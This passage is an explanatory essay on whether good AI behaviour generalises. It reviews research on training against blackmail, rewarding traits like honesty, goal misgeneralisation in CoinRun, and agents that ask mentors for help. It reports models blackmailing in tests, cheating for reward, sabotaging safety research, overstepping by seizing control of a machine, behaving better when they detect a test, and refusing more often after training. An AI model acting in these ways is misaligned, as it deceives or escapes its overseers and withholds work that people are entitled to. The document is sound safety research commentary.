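Every example in the second row showed an AI declining a temptation very like those in the tests, yet copying the right action helped much less than learning an explanation for it. To get the explanations, the researchers told the model that wrote the examples to be open about its uncertainty and to respect established rules, then removed these instructions before training.

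The advice data worked just as well with about 1/28 as many tokens, even though the AI in these examples only talks to a person and has no dilemma of its own. The topic alone doesn't explain this, because the rate of misaligned behaviour was 19% without the last step of producing the data. In that step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, the document that sets out how Claude should behave.

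Training on material close to a test can also make the test less useful. After training on artificial dilemmas like those in the tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have missed this difference.

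Training on material unlike the tests also helped. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though the stories weren't about blackmail. In a smaller Claude model, improvements from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety chats also produced a small improvement, even though the tools were never useful for the task.

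Together, these results are good evidence that safe behaviour can carry over to situations missing from the training data. But they come from Anthropic's smaller models and its own tests, and Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat where cheating earns a reward. The inconsistent results in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* are another reason for caution.

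### Rewarding general traits

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested reinforcement learning in the same way. They replaced 5% of a model's usual training data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for showing 15 traits, including honesty, openness to correction and care about irreversible harm. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation.

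The model trained on these traits did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had built for other purposes. The average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

In their strongest test of transfer, the 5% contained only conversations about health. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health. Its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.136 to 0.400, and its score for avoiding deception in its written reasoning rose from 0.595 to 0.663. Conversations about medication don't teach a model how to handle an impossible coding task, so it must have learned something more general.

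The model's gains came from rewarding the traits. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same multi-domain conversations but rewarded ordinary helpfulness instead, none of ten representative tests improved significantly, compared with seven when they rewarded the traits.

The trained model refused more often than the comparison model on the alignment tests (23.9% of answers compared with 13.2%), but this does not fully explain its better results. When Jagadeesh and colleagues looked only at cases where neither model had refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. Evaluation awareness, where a model behaves better because it recognises that it is being tested, is harder to rule out. On 16 tests built from real user data, which give a model fewer clues that it is in a test, the trained model did better on 14, but the average gain was only 3.6 points.

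Most of what alignment tests measure seems to be specific to each test, so a model that does well on one may not do well on the others. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 and found an average correlation between tests of only 0.107. The tests do share something, since the largest common factor explained 28% of the variation, compared with 15 to 21% expected by chance.

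Bad behaviour can spread in the same way. Jagadeesh and colleagues describe a study in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) gave models information about ways to cheat, then trained them on tasks where cheating earned a reward. At about the time the models learned to cheat, they also began to misbehave in other ways, such as trying to sabotage safety research. One remedy is inoculation prompting, in which trainers instruct the model to misbehave during training so that it is less likely to misbehave without that instruction. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a version of this reduced the wider misbehaviour.

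### Does capability generalise better than alignment?

The worry is that a successor will keep its skills in a new state but not its good conduct, much as the CoinRun agent could still jump over walls well. A successor that lost its skills too would pose little danger. Some alignment researchers think skills will usually carry over when good conduct doesn't, for two reasons.

Training on almost any task rewards competence, even if the task is badly designed. When OpenAI's agent took full control of its machine to change the time on a social media post, the reward strengthened both its technical skill and its bad conduct. Training good aims requires a much more precise reward, because a slightly wrong reward favours a slightly wrong aim.

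After training, a policy can have a reason to correct a false belief but none to correct a wrong goal. Suppose a cleaning robot has learned that all doors open inwards. When it pushes a door that opens outwards, the door won't move, so it tries pulling. The false belief gets in the way of whatever the robot is trying to do, which gives it a reason to correct the belief. Now suppose it has also learned to want clear floors, when its designers wanted a well-kept home. It throws away a manuscript left on the floor, and by its own standard nothing has gone wrong. It may understand perfectly well that the owner is upset, but that gives it no reason to want something else unless it already cares what the owner thinks.

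One reply is that language models have already learned about human norms from an enormous amount of text on promises, property and harm, so further training only has to get them to act on those norms. The advice data support this, since 3 million tokens is very little for teaching ethics from scratch.

But an agent can know a norm without acting on it. For example, it can explain why nobody should throw away another person's papers and then throw them away. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models*, compared the values that models state with the dialogue they write in 4,941 scenarios. They found consistent mismatches in both commercial and open models, even when the models reasoned explicitly first.

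A second reply is that broad training favours general dispositions because they are simpler than long lists of separate habits. Jagadeesh and colleagues draw on the idea that pretraining teaches a model to play many characters and later training selects one of them. If training selects an honest character in health conversations, that character is likely to be honest about code too. Their results fit this account, but so do those of MacDiarmid and colleagues, where rewards for cheating seem to have selected a worse character. Generalisation spreads whatever the rewards favoured, so it increases both the value of accurate rewards and the danger of inaccurate ones. Rewards also become harder to get right as a policy becomes more capable.

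The broad pessimistic claim that good behaviour doesn't generalise is no longer tenable for current language models. The narrower claim that a model with slightly bad dispositions won't correct them by itself holds up better, because the 2026 training results show only that developers can give a model better dispositions.

Good behaviour might carry over if the agent cared at all about what its designers meant. It would then treat an upset owner as evidence of a mistake, much like a door that won't open. According to a reply in *alignment can improve generalisation through more robustly*, a LessWrong discussion, a capable agent in CoinRun should consider "fetch the coin" and "go to the far right" about equally likely to be the goal, and then run an experiment or ask a person. The reply adds that an agent that can't do this is bad at science and therefore less dangerous.

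This argument is persuasive for an agent that is trying to find out what people want from it, but an agent that only wants to reach the wall has no such question to answer, however good it is at science. Researchers can test whether agents do stop and ask.

### Agents that ask for help

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested a CoinRun agent that was trained with the coin at the right-hand end of the level. In levels where the coin was elsewhere, the agent could request help from a second agent trained on those levels. It did so whenever it seemed unsure of its next action, according to one of five measures. Using any of the five raised its score.

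However, the agent mostly asked for help at the wrong time. It rarely asked when it met a coin in the middle of the level, which was the novelty. It usually ran past the coin to the wall and asked when the level didn't end. Trinh and colleagues then tried a standard novelty detector, both on the screen image and on the agent's internal representation of it. The detector did better than the five measures, but asking at random moments did about as well as the detector and significantly better than them.

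To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two idealised systems on the test levels to decide when to ask for help. The first received the screen as input, and asked at 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when there was none. The second received only the original agent's internal representation, and asked at 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without, apparently because it was reacting to ledges. They conclude that the agent's representation doesn't contain the coin. During training, the agent could get its reward without detecting the coin, so it never learned to represent the coin.

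Plaut reports a follow-up by Czempin and colleagues (2026), still under submission when he described it. Once an agent asked for help, the helper now took over for the rest of the level. The two best methods were very simple. In one, the agent asked when its most likely action had a low probability. In the other, it asked with a fixed probability at every step. More sophisticated detectors, including one using an ensemble of networks, did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask. Plaut suspects that a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than these detectors usually handle.

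The fixed-probability method works because levels that go wrong last longer. If an agent has a 0.5% chance of asking for help at each step, it asks in about 18% of levels that last 40 steps but in 87% of those that last 400. An agent stuck at the wall will therefore usually get help. Plaut points out that this depends on the wrong goal being harmless, since the agent loses only time at the wall. A robot that picks up a manuscript and bins it within a minute would probably not ask for help first.

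Language models may do better than agents trained on a single game, because they have learned to represent far more of the world than one game's rewards required. Plaut describes an experiment by Bonagiri and colleagues (2025) in which 12 models worked on 144 tasks with simulated tools. When a prompt told the models to quit if they couldn't rule out bad consequences or needed more information, safety rose by 0.40 on average and helpfulness fell by 0.03, both on scales from 0 to 3. A prompt that only mentioned the option of quitting raised safety by 0.17. The experiment didn't include a prompt that asked for care without mentioning quitting, so part of the gain may come from the reminder to be careful.

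A model can also show uncertainty about facts but not about its aims. Plaut describes another study, in which 15 language models answered multiple-choice questions. The probability a model gave to its top answer predicted whether that answer was right, and did so better in more capable models. This is encouraging for questions with an answer key, but the CoinRun agent had a different problem, because it ran past the coin with no uncertainty about where to go.

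### Shaping or caution?

Developers have two ways to deal with states they can't cover in training: shaping what the policy learns so that good behaviour carries over, or making it cautious wherever it is unsure.

| | Shaping what generalises | Caution when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| What it relies on | Accurate rewards or good explanations in varied situations | A sign that the state is unfamiliar, and a safe fallback or someone to ask |
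| Main cost | Preparing the data, and some needless refusals | Human time, and unfinished work |
| How it fails | The policy confidently applies the wrong rule | The policy doesn't notice that it should be unsure |

The downsides look modest so far. In Jagadeesh and colleagues' study, refusals in everyday conversations rose from 1.5% to 2.7%, which would mean 12,000 extra refusals per million conversations. Those refusals would be a nuisance, but a small one compared with a successful attack on another company. The burden of caution is harder to estimate, because the theorems on asking a mentor allow a very large number of questions and many agents may need answers at once.

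Plaut acknowledges that a misaligned agent would misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking for help. He proposes making caution part of training, with an agent that is uncertain about its own objective and so has a reason to ask. But that caution would have to generalise like any other trait, and the agent might learn to ask only in the kinds of situation where trainers had rewarded questions.

The two methods may also fail together. A cleaning robot that can't tell a manuscript from junk mail won't stop to ask about it, and respecting other people's property won't help if the robot doesn't recognise the manuscript as property. The CoinRun agent failed in a similar way. A language model very probably represents the difference between a manuscript and junk mail, but in some of the states that a more capable successor creates, good behaviour may depend on distinctions that no text describes.

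Developers can measure some of this before release. They could train a model so that two goals always coincide, then put it in situations where the goals conflict and count how often it asks before it acts. If it asks only afterwards, as the CoinRun agent did, nobody should rely on its caution around irreversible actions. A good result would be stronger evidence if it held across several model sizes and for conflicts the trainers had not thought of, which a separate team could design without seeing the training data.
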